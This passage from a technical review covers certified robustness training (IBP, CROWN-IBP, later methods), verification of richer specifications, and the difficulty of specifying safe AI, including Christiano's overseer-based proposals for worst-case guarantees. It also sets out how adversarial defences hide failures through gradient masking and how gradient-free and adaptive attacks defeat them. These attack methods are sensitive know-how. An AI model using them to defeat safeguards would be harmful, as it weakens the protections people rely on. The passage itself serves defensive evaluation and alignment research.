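
h₁ = ReLU(−2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₂).

The new network gives the same label everywhere in the box, and its true worst margin is still −0.4. But x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so IBP computes that h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at least 0.4, which gives the exact worst margin of −0.4. Both networks have a loss of 0.31 on the unaltered input. The worst-case part of the loss falls from 0.80 for the first to 0.51 for the second, so training that lowers L will favour the second.

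The difference comes from how x₁ affects the margin. In the first network, raising x₁ raises both h₁ and h₂, and while both are on, the two effects cancel in h₁ − h₂. IBP doesn't account for the cancellation and counts both effects as uncertainty. The second network doesn't use x₁.

This gives a precise condition for when IBP is exact. Suppose every unit stays on throughout the box. The network is then a chain of matrix multiplications, and the effect of one pixel on the margin is the sum of its effects along all paths through the network. With c′ for the merged last layer and W₁, W₂ and so on for the earlier ones, compare the amounts by which the margin can move:

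true: ε × the sum of the entries of |c′ᵀ ⋯ W₂W₁|,

IBP: ε × the sum of the entries of |c′|ᵀ ⋯ |W₂| |W₁|.

IBP's amount is never smaller than the true amount. The two are equal exactly when, for each pixel, no path raises the margin while another lowers it. In the first network at radius 0.1, where both units are on, the true amount is 0.2 and IBP's is 0.4. IBP's bound for such a network is therefore exact only if the network's paths never cancel. If they do cancel, there will be some true property that IBP cannot prove.

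A network can sometimes avoid cancellation without losing anything useful, as in this example. More often, avoiding it probably rules out useful computations, since a network may need to combine features that share pixels. Gowal and colleagues found a sign of this in their trained networks, whose first-layer filters had mostly near-zero weights. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, so larger networks are preferable. But larger networks also make the intervals grow faster early in training, which is Gowal and colleagues' main reason for raising ε so carefully.

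Zhang and colleagues found that the adaptation is specific to IBP. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST with IBP and checked it at radius 0.3. IBP guaranteed an error of at most 10.68%. CROWN is normally the tighter method, but it could guarantee only an error of at most 65.26%, because the training had not adapted the network to CROWN's straight-line approximations.

It is less clear why training on tighter bounds should give worse networks. Zhang and colleagues observed that Wong and Kolter's method kept a layer's weights small, and even shrank them as ε grew, while the verified error climbed. They conjecture that an optimiser can tighten a complicated bound most easily by shrinking the weights, which leaves the network too weak to do its task. IBP's calculation, by contrast, has the form of an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, which standard training methods handle well. According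 to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Jovanović and others later attributed the worse results to discontinuities that tighter bounds introduce into the loss, which make it harder to minimise.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the DeepMind results, as a baseline for their own method. The check was not fully independent, because Gowal and Stanforth of the DeepMind group co-wrote the paper, Zhang did part of the work as an intern at DeepMind, and the experiments used the same code.

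Their results matched the published ones on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gowal's team told them that the IBP figure of 68.44% had required an additional loss term, computed on images found by an attack, that was not in the published loss. Without it, the guaranteed error was 73.52% with IBP and 72.91% with the exact solver. The published method therefore improved on the earlier 78.22% by about five percentage points, roughly half the reported gain, and was barely better than the group's own earlier method, which had reached 73.33%.

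Their new method, CROWN-IBP, helps with the difficult early phase of training. Full CROWN needs a separate backward calculation for the units of every hidden layer, which is too slow to repeat at each training step. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden layers' intervals from IBP and does only one backward calculation, from the output. Training starts with this bound, which is tighter than IBP's, and moves gradually to plain IBP as the network adapts. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear relaxations do well, the researchers kept the tighter bound throughout.

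CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error at every radius tested. The error fell to 7.02% on MNIST at 0.3 and, without the extra attack term, to 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it was 46.03%, just below the 46.11% that had been the exception in DeepMind's results. CROWN-IBP also trained more reliably across a range of network designs, whereas plain IBP sometimes failed to converge if ε rose too quickly.

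### Mixing attacks with bounds

The attack term that the DeepMind team added to its CIFAR-10 run anticipated later methods. Training only on IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss reduces accuracy to prevent failures that may not exist, so later researchers trained on a loss between that overestimate and the loss an attack finds.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe two such methods. SABR, from 2023, uses an attack to find a bad point in the box and then applies IBP only to a smaller box around that point. MTL-IBP, from 2024, is a weighted average,

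α · (worst-case loss from IBP) + (1 − α) · (loss on the picture an attack finds).

Neither quantity is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the network is robust. The researchers verify the finished network separately, with a sound method, so the training loss only has to help find weights for which that verification succeeds.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* trains a second network to match the teacher's internal features while also minimizing a certified loss. The paper reports that teachers without adversarial training gave worse results. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses only the teacher's outputs. It runs the new network on an attacked picture, compares the resulting label probabilities with the teacher's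 for the unaltered picture, and adds the usual IBP loss.

The next table compares the 2018 results with recent ones at the same radii. Each cell gives the verified error followed by the ordinary error.

| Data and radius | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | Plain IBP, better tuned | AD-CERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.23% / 1.06% | 1.74% / 1.13% | 1.47% / 0.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.05% / 1.66% | 6.00% / 1.48% | 6.02% / 1.15% |
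| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.98% / 29.84% | 44.01% / 30.82% | 34.92% / 20.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 67.96% / 50.51% | 64.65% / 49.02% | 64.16% / 46.31% |

The middle column gives results for IBP with later improvements to network design and initialisation. The first row's result comes from a 2025 benchmark that Melis and colleagues cite, and the rest come from Kaulen and colleagues, who ran an automated search over training settings.

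At 2/255 the newer methods have clearly helped. AD-CERT's verified error is nine points below that of well-tuned IBP, and its ordinary error is lower too. At 8/255 the difference in verified error is half a point, and on MNIST at 0.3 there is practically none. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, and that earlier papers made newer methods look better by comparing them with badly tuned IBP. In the tuning search, one setting that helped was the gradual decline of κ, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

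Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point deserve little trust in any case. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using results on the test images, and they did the same for comparison. When they chose settings using separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The proofs remain valid for the images they cover, but the percentages somewhat overstate how well the methods would do on new images.

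The best result at 8/255 comes from SortNet, a different kind of network introduced in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). Its design guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input value. If the true label leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can overturn it, and checking this takes a single run of the network. SortNet's verified error at 8/255 is 59.61%, compared with 64.16% for AD-CERT, and its ordinary error is slightly lower. A similar design in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) had already beaten IBP by 6.23 points on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, however, SortNet's verified error is 43.06%, about eight points worse than AD-CERT's. Building the guarantee into the network seems to help mainly when the radius is large.

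### What provability costs

Gowal and colleagues tested how far verified training would scale by using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The network had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units. The radius, which is the most any pixel value could change, was 1/255, or one brightness step.

| Training | Ordinary error | Attacked error | Verified error |
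|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.84% | 100.00% | no useful bound |
| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | no useful bound |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

An error of 93.87% means the network is guaranteed to be right on about six pictures in a hundred, whereas a network that always gives the same answer would be right on one in a thousand. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first such guarantee on ImageNet. To get it, they accepted a network that labels only 16% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 51% under standard training. They used IBP alone for the check because the exact solver was too slow for a network of this size.

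The adversarially trained network's ordinary error is less than three points above the standard network's, and the attack fails on about 30% of pictures. Resisting this particular attack therefore required little loss of accuracy, and most of the accuracy lost in training for provable robustness came from making a proof possible. This conclusion is tentative because 70.03% is only the error under this attack, and a stronger one might find many more failures.

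Melis and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with a stronger set of attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher labels 73.55% of unaltered pictures correctly and withstands the attacks on 41.99%. The network trained for verification scores 53.69% and 36.69%, but a verifier can prove that 35.84% of its answers are robust, nearly all of those that withstood the attacks. For the teacher, the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Choosing the verifiable network therefore means giving up almost 20 points of ordinary accuracy. On MNIST the same choice lowers accuracy by less than one point, and at radius 0.3 the verified network withstands slightly more attacks than its teacher.

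The weight κ lets a developer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for verified robustness, but a large loss in one can bring only a small gain in the other. When Zhang and colleagues tested plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a final κ of 1/2 gave an ordinary error of 49.01% and a verified error of 72.68%. Lowering the final κ to 0 raised the ordinary error by more than nine percentage points and cut the verified error by less than two.

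Most of the recent experiments still use small pictures and a standard convolutional network with seven layers. Even at this size, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of computing to verify the MTL-IBP networks for one CIFAR-10 radius, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and barely changed the comparison. They recommend training networks that can be verified with little computing, which was the original attraction of IBP.

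Larger and more varied image datasets remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues found gives provably correct labels for 30.67% of images at a radius of 1/255. For ImageNet, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* reported proofs for 9.54% of images, a record in 2022.

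## Properties beyond small image changes, and who writes them down

Nearly all the proofs described so far show that a picture keeps its correct label when its pixels change slightly. Users often care about other properties. In a self-driving car, confusing cats with dogs does little harm, but taking a tree for another vehicle is a serious error. Chongli Qin, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and others at DeepMind give this example in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, where they try to prove three richer properties. A second DeepMind paper from 2019 deals with text.

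### Energy, sums and the size of a mistake

A general specification has the form

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every permitted input x,

where y is the network's output for x. The inequality cᵀz + d ≤ 0 is the special case in which F is linear in the output. If F contains squares or exponentials, its graph is curved and a linear program can't represent it exactly. The researchers therefore enclose the graph in a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, much as the triangle encloses a ReLU. They then maximise F over that region, as they would for a linear specification.

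Their physical example is a pendulum with friction. A network with just 120 parameters predicts the pendulum's state a tenth of a second ahead. Friction only removes energy, so every prediction should satisfy

E(predicted state) ≤ E(current state), with E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the pendulum's mass, l its length, h its height, ω its angular velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. Because E contains a square, the researchers use a semidefinite relaxation.

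The researchers trained two versions of the network. The plain version learned only to match a simulator's next state, while the penalized version was also penalized for getting the energy wrong. The plain version had the lower prediction error on test data, 0.054 against 0.072. But at a radius of 0.06, the verifier proved the energy property around only 34.53% of test states for the plain version, compared with 64.16% for the penalized one. When the researchers chained 200 predictions together, the plain version's pendulum kept swinging, while the penalized version's came to rest, as it did in the simulator. The specification exposed a fault that didn't show up in the usual test score, though the paper shows this for only one trajectory.

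Three numbers describe a state, so the researchers could also compare their proofs with a brute-force check of more than 239,000 grid points. At a radius of 0.02, which moves the pendulum by about a centimetre, the brute-force check found no violation around 73.98% of test states, and the verifier proved the property around 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap was 22 percentage points. The paper attributes these figures to the other version, but they probably describe the plain one, because they are inconsistent with the 64.16% above. The verifier missed little at the smaller radius, and the network did create energy near about a quarter of the test states.

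The next property concerns what happens after classification. Suppose an accounting system reads handwritten digits and adds them up. The researchers limit the expected error in the total:

the sum, over all possible readings, of (probability of the reading) × |total read − true total| ≤ 1.

They tested this on a digit classifier with 15,880 parameters. Here the relaxation has to handle products of probabilities and gets looser as the number of digits grows. According to the main text, for two digits at a radius of two brightness steps, the share of cases with a proof was less than 1.5 percentage points below the share that an attack failed to break. In an appendix, the same gap is 4.2 points, rising to 26.1 for four digits.

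The last property grades mistakes by how far apart two labels are in meaning. If i is the true label, the network must satisfy

the sum, over labels j, of d(i, j) × P(j | x) ≤ 0.23,

where P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to label j and d(i, j) is a distance taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, any two animals are at most 0.22 apart, and so are any two vehicles, while an animal and a vehicle are at least 0.26 apart. A network that is certain a cat is a deer therefore passes, and one that is certain a cat is a truck fails.

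Each probability is a ratio of exponentials. The researchers multiply out the denominator, then bound each remaining exponential below by its own curve and above by a straight line. Solving a linear program then took roughly 3 to 10 seconds per image for a network with 860,000 parameters. At radii up to 6/255, the share of images with a proof was less than 0.9 percentage points below the share on which attacks failed, so the verifier was almost exact for this property.

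The formula itself is less satisfactory. The distance between "cat" and "truck" is 0.28. If the network gives a photograph of a cat an 80% probability of being a truck and a 20% probability of being a cat, the expected distance is 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. This is within the limit, yet the network's answer is "truck", so even a sound proof of this property does not rule out the kind of mistake the researchers wanted to exclude. A separate limit on the total probability of all vehicles would fix this case, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

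The set of inputs was also hard to define. The researchers wanted to prove each property for all reasonable inputs, but they could not say what counts as a reasonable input to a digit classifier, so they settled for small boxes around test examples.

### Synonyms and typing errors

Text needs a different kind of input set, because words don't change by small amounts. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) studied sentence classifiers. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply verification to neural networks for language. They required the label to stay correct after any combination of up to δ substitutions. Each substitution replaces a word with a listed synonym or a character with its neighbour on an American keyboard.

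The main test used SST, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The number of variants grows very quickly, and a single SST sentence can have 1,436,026 of them with up to three typing errors.

The networks represent each word or character as a list of numbers, so a whole sentence is a point x in a space of many dimensions. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the points for sentences with one substitution. A box around all of these would also contain sentences with every word replaced at once. Huang and colleagues use a smaller region, the convex hull of x and the points

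x + δ(pₘ − x), one for each single substitution m.

This region contains every permitted sentence. For example, when δ = 2, a sentence with substitutions at two different positions is x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x), which lies halfway between x + 2(p₁ − x) and x + 2(p₂ − x). The same averaging works for larger δ. Each unit in the first layer has its highest and lowest values at corners of the region, so the verifier evaluates only the corners and then uses ordinary IBP for the remaining layers.

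The networks were small, with one convolutional layer of 100 filters followed by one to three ordinary layers. The number of variants is finite, so the researchers could run the network on every one and calculate the true worst-case error, which is rarely possible with images. The table gives their results on SST with up to three changes.

| Changes | Training | Ordinary error | Attacked error | True worst-case error |
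|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Standard | 20.2% | 63.5% | 89.7% |
| Typing errors | Adversarial | 21.0% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Typing errors | IBP | 25.8% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Synonyms | Standard | 15.2% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Synonyms | Adversarial | 15.0% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Synonyms | IBP | 18.3% | 22.8% | 23.5% |

Adversarial training appeared to have nearly solved the problem of typing errors because the attack used to test it missed failures on about half of the test sentences. For example, the attack found no way to fool one network that correctly classified "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but changing "seen" to "sern" switched the classification to positive. With IBP training, accuracy under attack matched the true worst-case accuracy, but ordinary accuracy was 5.6 points lower. Synonym substitutions created far fewer variants for the attack to miss, and IBP's advantage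 over adversarial training was only about two points.

The synonyms came from an automatically filtered database of paraphrases, and the proofs depend on the quality of that database. In one failure the researchers list, changing a film that "fails loudly" to one that "fails aloud" changes the label from negative to positive. The label should have stayed negative, but few readers would call the two phrases equivalent. The rule also doesn't cover rephrased sentences or added text.

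Choosing word representations that keep synonyms close together shrinks the region. For a network with standard training and δ = 1, this raised the share of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2 percentage points. The researchers expected the bounds to loosen in deeper networks, and they didn't test attention, the central operation in today's language models.

### The specification objection

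For each of these properties, somebody already had a formula or a list to start from. Verification needs a statement of the property being checked, and nobody can write one for the good behaviour of an advanced AI system. Kohli raised this problem in the podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published. He said that "you can only verify what you can specify", and that deciding what to verify was a more critical problem than proving it. If an equation describes a concept, researchers can check whether a network is consistent with it, but nobody has an equation for a cat. People manage without one because they share concepts. If someone calls a child's four-wheeled scooter a car, a friend can explain the mistake. Kohli did not think that researchers could assume that a machine shared these concepts.

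He expected the difficulty to grow as systems became more general. A limited language is enough to describe what a system should do on one narrow task, but a system that could solve any problem would need a language able to express any instruction. He called this a challenge unique to AGI.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter and later joined DeepMind, sharpened the objection in 2019. Mistakes by traffic lights and by advanced AI can both be extremely harmful. Shah guessed that engineers can formally write down the safety constraints for traffic lights. One is that crossing streams of traffic never get a green light together. Engineers can't do this for advanced AI, which Shah saw as a difference in kind from earlier software problems. He thought Kohli would disagree, but wasn't sure why.

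Kohli's comparison with software may explain it. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, yet engineers now have good tools that settle the question for many programs. He took this as evidence that people can make progress on problems that look hopeless. But "the program stops" is easy to state, and the difficulty was entirely in proving it. The precedent therefore gives some reason to hope for better verifiers, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the right property to verify.

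Even a formally exact specification can be wrong. In the discussion of that newsletter, Shah described students who ask a computer to generate a sorting program and specify only that each item in the output be smaller than all later ones. The computer often returns a program that outputs an empty list, which satisfies the specification because the students forgot to require that the output contain the original items.

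The DeepMind group's answer was that AI systems should learn specifications. Kohli and colleagues wrote in the outlook of their March 2019 post that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, so more capable agents would need to start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from people's evaluations of their behaviour. The post gives no method for this. When a reader asked Shah whether a fuller account existed, he knew of none.

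DeepMind's other safety team was working on something close to it. Leike and colleagues' reward model is in effect a learned specification, since it turns a user's feedback into a score for behaviour. They also listed formal verification among five ways to establish trust in a trained agent, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. But a proof that an agent satisfies a learned model doesn't show that the model has learned the right thing. Verified training could even make things worse, because an optimiser might, as the sorting program did, find outputs that the model wrongly scores highly.

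Later discussion was mostly pessimistic about proofs. A 2021 issue of the Alignment Newsletter summarised an analysis by Quinn Dougherty, who distinguished three possibilities: people may be able to specify safe AI in a form a computer can check, only in mathematical or philosophical terms, or not at all. Formal verification applies only to the first case, which hardly anyone seemed to expect. One commenter preferred to test systems against learned models of safety properties, assuming such models are good but imperfect. Another, who builds testing tools, thought writing properties in code was useful even without proof, because it clarifies what people want and lets a computer search for counterexamples.

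### Christiano's ways round the objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already suggested three ways round the problem in February 2018, as part of a wider case for worst-case guarantees. He thought that, at first sight, specification seemed more likely to be a fatal flaw in verification than the difficulty of the proofs. His proposals rely on an overseer, a person or system that can examine a model's input and output and recognise when the output is catastrophically bad. The goal is a model that never produces an output the overseer would reject.

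One way is to use a model of the overseer as the specification. Nobody can write a formula for a person's judgment, but researchers can train a network S to predict it. They then try to prove, for the model f that they want to deploy, that

S(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every permitted x,

where a positive value means that S predicts a rejection. This has the same form as F(x, y) ≤ 0, so in principle a verifier could treat S as extra layers on top of f. S does not have to run after deployment, so it can be much slower than f, and researchers can spend that extra computation on making it reliable. Verification would then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. But everything depends on whether S is right, so the problem has moved from f to S.

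Amplification is meant to build trust in S gradually. It creates a stronger overseer from a weaker one, for example by letting a person break a question into parts and pass them to several copies of an AI assistant. The steps are:

1. Obtain a trusted model of the weaker overseer.
2. Combine many uses of it into a model of the stronger overseer, which is trustworthy because its parts are.
3. Verify a new, faster model against this combination.
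4. Use the verified model as the starting point for the next round.

No earlier round can supply the first trusted model, so it needs another source. Christiano suggested restricting it to a narrow range of questions or using weaker models for which guarantees are more feasible. Another option was to start the first round without people, from a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

Christiano's remaining idea avoids a written specification. He observed that a verifier gives an imaginary adversary extra powers. In the small network used earlier, IBP lets the adversary set h₁ to 1.1 and h₂ to 0.9, although no single input in the box produces both values. If even this stronger adversary can't cause a failure, no real input can, and the proof is far shorter than a list of every input. Christiano proposed starting with a checker that detects catastrophes in a model's actual behaviour. Researchers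 would extend it to cover the adversary's impossible moves, then train an adversary to defeat the model under the extended checker.

If a trained adversary finds no failures, that doesn't prove there are none, and Christiano accepted that the result would have only a statistical meaning. It is also unclear how a checker should judge behaviour that can't happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has a related plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, make the estimate hard to game, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

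Christiano considered none of the three ideas satisfactory on its own. One reader objected to using an overseer as a specification, because verification methods usually assume unlimited, fast access to the specification and an overseer takes a lot of resources to consult. Christiano replied that the specification would need only somewhat more resources than the model itself, so verification should need only somewhat more too. The reader then argued that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training, especially in complex environments. Christiano answered that this depends on the property, and that verification may add little overhead if the task needs nearly all of a model's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy. The reader agreed that the number of queries was not a clear obstacle.

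The text experiments give Christiano's side some support. IBP covers all 1.4 million variants of a sentence in one calculation that takes little compute, so a verifier doesn't have to query a specification one input at a time. But this works only if the verifier has access to the specification's internal calculations, which it could have if the specification is a learned model S but not if it is a person.

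The reader also doubted that anyone could extend a specification to all inputs after consulting the overseer on only a few. Christiano's replies about cost don't answer that doubt. S would learn from a limited number of the overseer's judgments, and the verifier would then rely on it for all inputs, including ones unlike any the overseer had seen.

### How far the verified properties got

The energy property is necessary but far from sufficient for a good pendulum model. A network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless would satisfy it for every state the real pendulum can be in, because a motionless hanging pendulum has the least energy. Kohli and colleagues intended such properties to supplement training data, which this network would fit badly. Partial specifications can be valuable when used this way. For example, a rule against giving crossing roads a green light at the same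 time prevents crashes, even though it doesn't describe good traffic management.

The limits on sums and on distances in meaning were an advance on requiring a fixed label. They come closer to alignment because they measure a mistake by its consequences or by how much people would mind it. But the distances for CIFAR-10 fit in a table of 45 numbers, one for each pair of labels, and the formula built on them still allowed a cat to be labelled a truck. An agent that acts in the world can make too many kinds of mistakes to list in such a table.

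None of the networks in these two papers chose actions, and the researchers didn't verify any of them against a learned specification, which Christiano's first two ideas require. Size is another obstacle. If S takes somewhat more computation to run than the model it judges, as Christiano assumed, the verifier has to handle a combined network that takes more than twice as much computation as the model alone. The largest network with a reported parameter count in the two papers had 860,000 parameters, and in 2026 verifiers still can't handle a whole language model, even without S.

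## Attacks: testing whether reported defences work

A defence is a change to a model or its training that is intended to make attacks fail. In 2018 verifiers could not handle most of the networks that people wanted to protect, so researchers who proposed a defence usually attacked their own model and reported how often it still answered correctly. In February 2018 Uesato and colleagues repeated such tests on five defences, using stronger attacks. Accuracy fell to 10% or less for four of the five.

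Papers on this subject mostly report accuracy under attack (100% minus the error under attack), which is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Why a weak attack flatters a model

The adversarial risk L, the average over test examples of the largest loss within ε of each one, is too hard to compute exactly. Researchers therefore run an attack f, which returns one altered picture f(x, y) for each test example, and measure

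L̂(f) = average over test examples (x, y) of [ the loss at f(x, y) ].

Uesato and colleagues call this a surrogate for L. The attack's picture lies inside the box, so its loss can't exceed the largest loss there, and L̂(f) ≤ L for every attack. Any error therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, and more test pictures don't remove it. The error in an ordinary test score is due to chance, so it can go in either direction and shrinks with more test data.

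The model's obscurity to the attack is the size of that error:

Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f).

Since L is unknown, so is the obscurity, but any stronger attack g gives a lower bound on it. L is at least L̂(g), so the obscurity to f is at least L̂(g) − L̂(f). If the loss is the error rate, this difference is how many percentage points lower the model's accuracy is under g than under f. Developers who keep any change that lowers L̂(f) may end up with a model that has as many failures as before, but ones that f is too weak to find.

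### How a defence hides failures without removing them

Most attacks use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and puts the picture back inside the box if it has left.

Gradient masking is any feature of a model that makes the gradient useless for finding the inputs on which the model fails, without removing those inputs. For example, an undefended classifier altered to report only its top label, with full confidence, makes exactly the same mistakes as before. But a tiny change to a pixel now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow.

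When the gradient was unusable, researchers often used transfer attacks instead. They altered pictures until they fooled the undefended model, then tested the defended model on them. The usefulness of this test depends on how similar the two models are. If the defence merely moves the failures to other pictures, the transfer attack misses them and the defence looks strong.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any test, whether the attack would find failing inputs if the model had them. That is often much easier to answer than whether the model has any. They call a model transparent if some efficient attack finds nearly all of its failures, and they want developers to aim for transparent models. A developer who has to know before deployment whether a system can fail catastrophically is worse off when its failures are hard to find, though someone guarding the system might be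 glad of it.

### A search that needs no gradient

Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) to attack models with masked gradients. SPSA, which James Spall published in 1992, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone.

In each trial, the attack picks +1 or −1 at random for every pixel, and these signs together define a direction. It measures the loss at two points, one a small step δ from the current picture in that direction and the other an equal step the opposite way. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2δ, estimates the slope of the loss in that direction. Multiplying the slope by a pixel's +1 or −1 gives a rough estimate of the gradient for that pixel, and the attack averages many such estimates before it changes the picture.

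Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. In the direction (+1, +1) the slope is 4, so the estimate is (4, 4). In the direction (+1, −1) the slope is 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, 1), which is correct. In each trial the other pixels distort a pixel's estimate, but they raise it as often as they lower it, so the distortion averages out.

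The size of the step also matters, because a gradient describes the loss only in an infinitely small region around the picture. If the model rounds its input, as image compression does, the loss is flat almost everywhere and changes in jumps. A finite step can cross a jump and so measure the change in loss.

SPSA needs far more computation than PGD, and with too little it becomes a weak attack that can make an undefended network look robust. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues report running it on an undefended ImageNet classifier at a radius of 2/255. The classifier still got 29% of the 100 test images right when SPSA used 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048, and none with 8,192.

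### Four defences fail and one holds

The table gives the main results. The "earlier test" figures come from DeepMind's reruns of the kind of attack each defence had already faced, so they differ somewhat from the originally published figures.

| Defence | Data and radius | Accuracy, earlier test | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
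| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% | Gradient, averaged over the randomness |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what typical pictures look like, to make each picture more typical before classifying it. It adjusts the picture in many steps, and the gradient vanishes as it is passed back through them. SPSA doesn't need the gradient, because it uses only the system's inputs and outputs. This result is the least certain in the table. The attack was so slow that the researchers tried it on only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other defences, and they used their own version of the adjustment procedure. They also point out that a longer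 search might find more failures.

The same generative model could also be used to flag untypical pictures. When set to flag 1% of normal pictures by mistake, it caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Uesato and colleagues then used PGD to search for pictures that were both misclassified and typical, and the model caught none of them at the same setting.

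The guided denoiser, a network that cleans a picture before the classifier sees it, won a competition for defences at NIPS in 2017, against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of how it worked. It does not mask the gradient. In their own test, its developers had left the denoiser out when preparing the attack, and ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced the accuracy to zero.

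The runner-up in that competition resized and padded each picture by random amounts. Its developers had tested it with an attack averaged over 21 fixed resizing patterns, which may have fitted the attack pictures too closely to those 21. The DeepMind researchers drew new random patterns throughout their attack, so it had to work on average over all of them.

Only two of the four failures needed a gradient-free search. For the other two, applying a standard method to the complete system was enough.

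Uesato's team had not expected adversarial training to produce networks that mask their gradients, but they checked. A network can learn to do this during training, and earlier work had found it happening when the training attack took only one step. The team trained a network by the method of Aleksander Madry and others, which uses many steps of PGD. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, so the gradient-free attack, SPSA, was weaker. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. The team called this result far from conclusive, but it is some evidence against masking, because the two attacks search in different ways and masking that stops one need not stop the other.

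### An independent result and the guidelines that followed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reached nearly the same conclusion in the same month. They examined nine defences without proofs of robustness that had been accepted at that year's ICLR conference, all reported to be robust even against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks.

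The DeepMind group also broke three of these defences. For one of them, PixelDefend, the developers had reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier, while DeepMind's rerun with a transfer attack started from 75%, so the size of the drop depends on which figure is used as the starting point. The final accuracies were close, at 9% and 10%.

However, DeepMind's SPSA does not use the model's gradient, whereas Athalye and colleagues approximate it. If a step in the model has no useful gradient, they run the real model forwards but replace that step with a similar, smooth function when they compute the gradient. JPEG compression, for instance, returns almost the same picture it receives, so the attack can compute the gradient as if the compression did nothing. For randomised defences, they average over the randomness, much as the DeepMind group did.

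One of the defences they tested, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy at a radius of about 8/255. The new attack cut this to 30%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which achieves 47%. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one. Its developers' own tests had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure, because pictures prepared on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without.

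Athalye and colleagues covered more defences and explained better how each one hid its failures. DeepMind's paper added obscurity as a quantity that people can reason about in advance, and the researchers predicted which four defences would fail. They also released an open-source general attack that needs no analysis of a defence's inner workings, and checked adversarial training with a different kind of search. Their motive was broader than security, because they wanted to know about catastrophic failures before deployment, and they cite and thank Paul Christiano.

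A year later, several of the field's leading researchers turned these lessons into guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They write that the tests of most published defences are soon found to be faulty. Above all, they call for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also recommend at least one gradient-free attack, naming SPSA as an option, mainly to test for masking. If it often succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient is probably misleading. DeepMind had made this comparison on the adversarially trained network.

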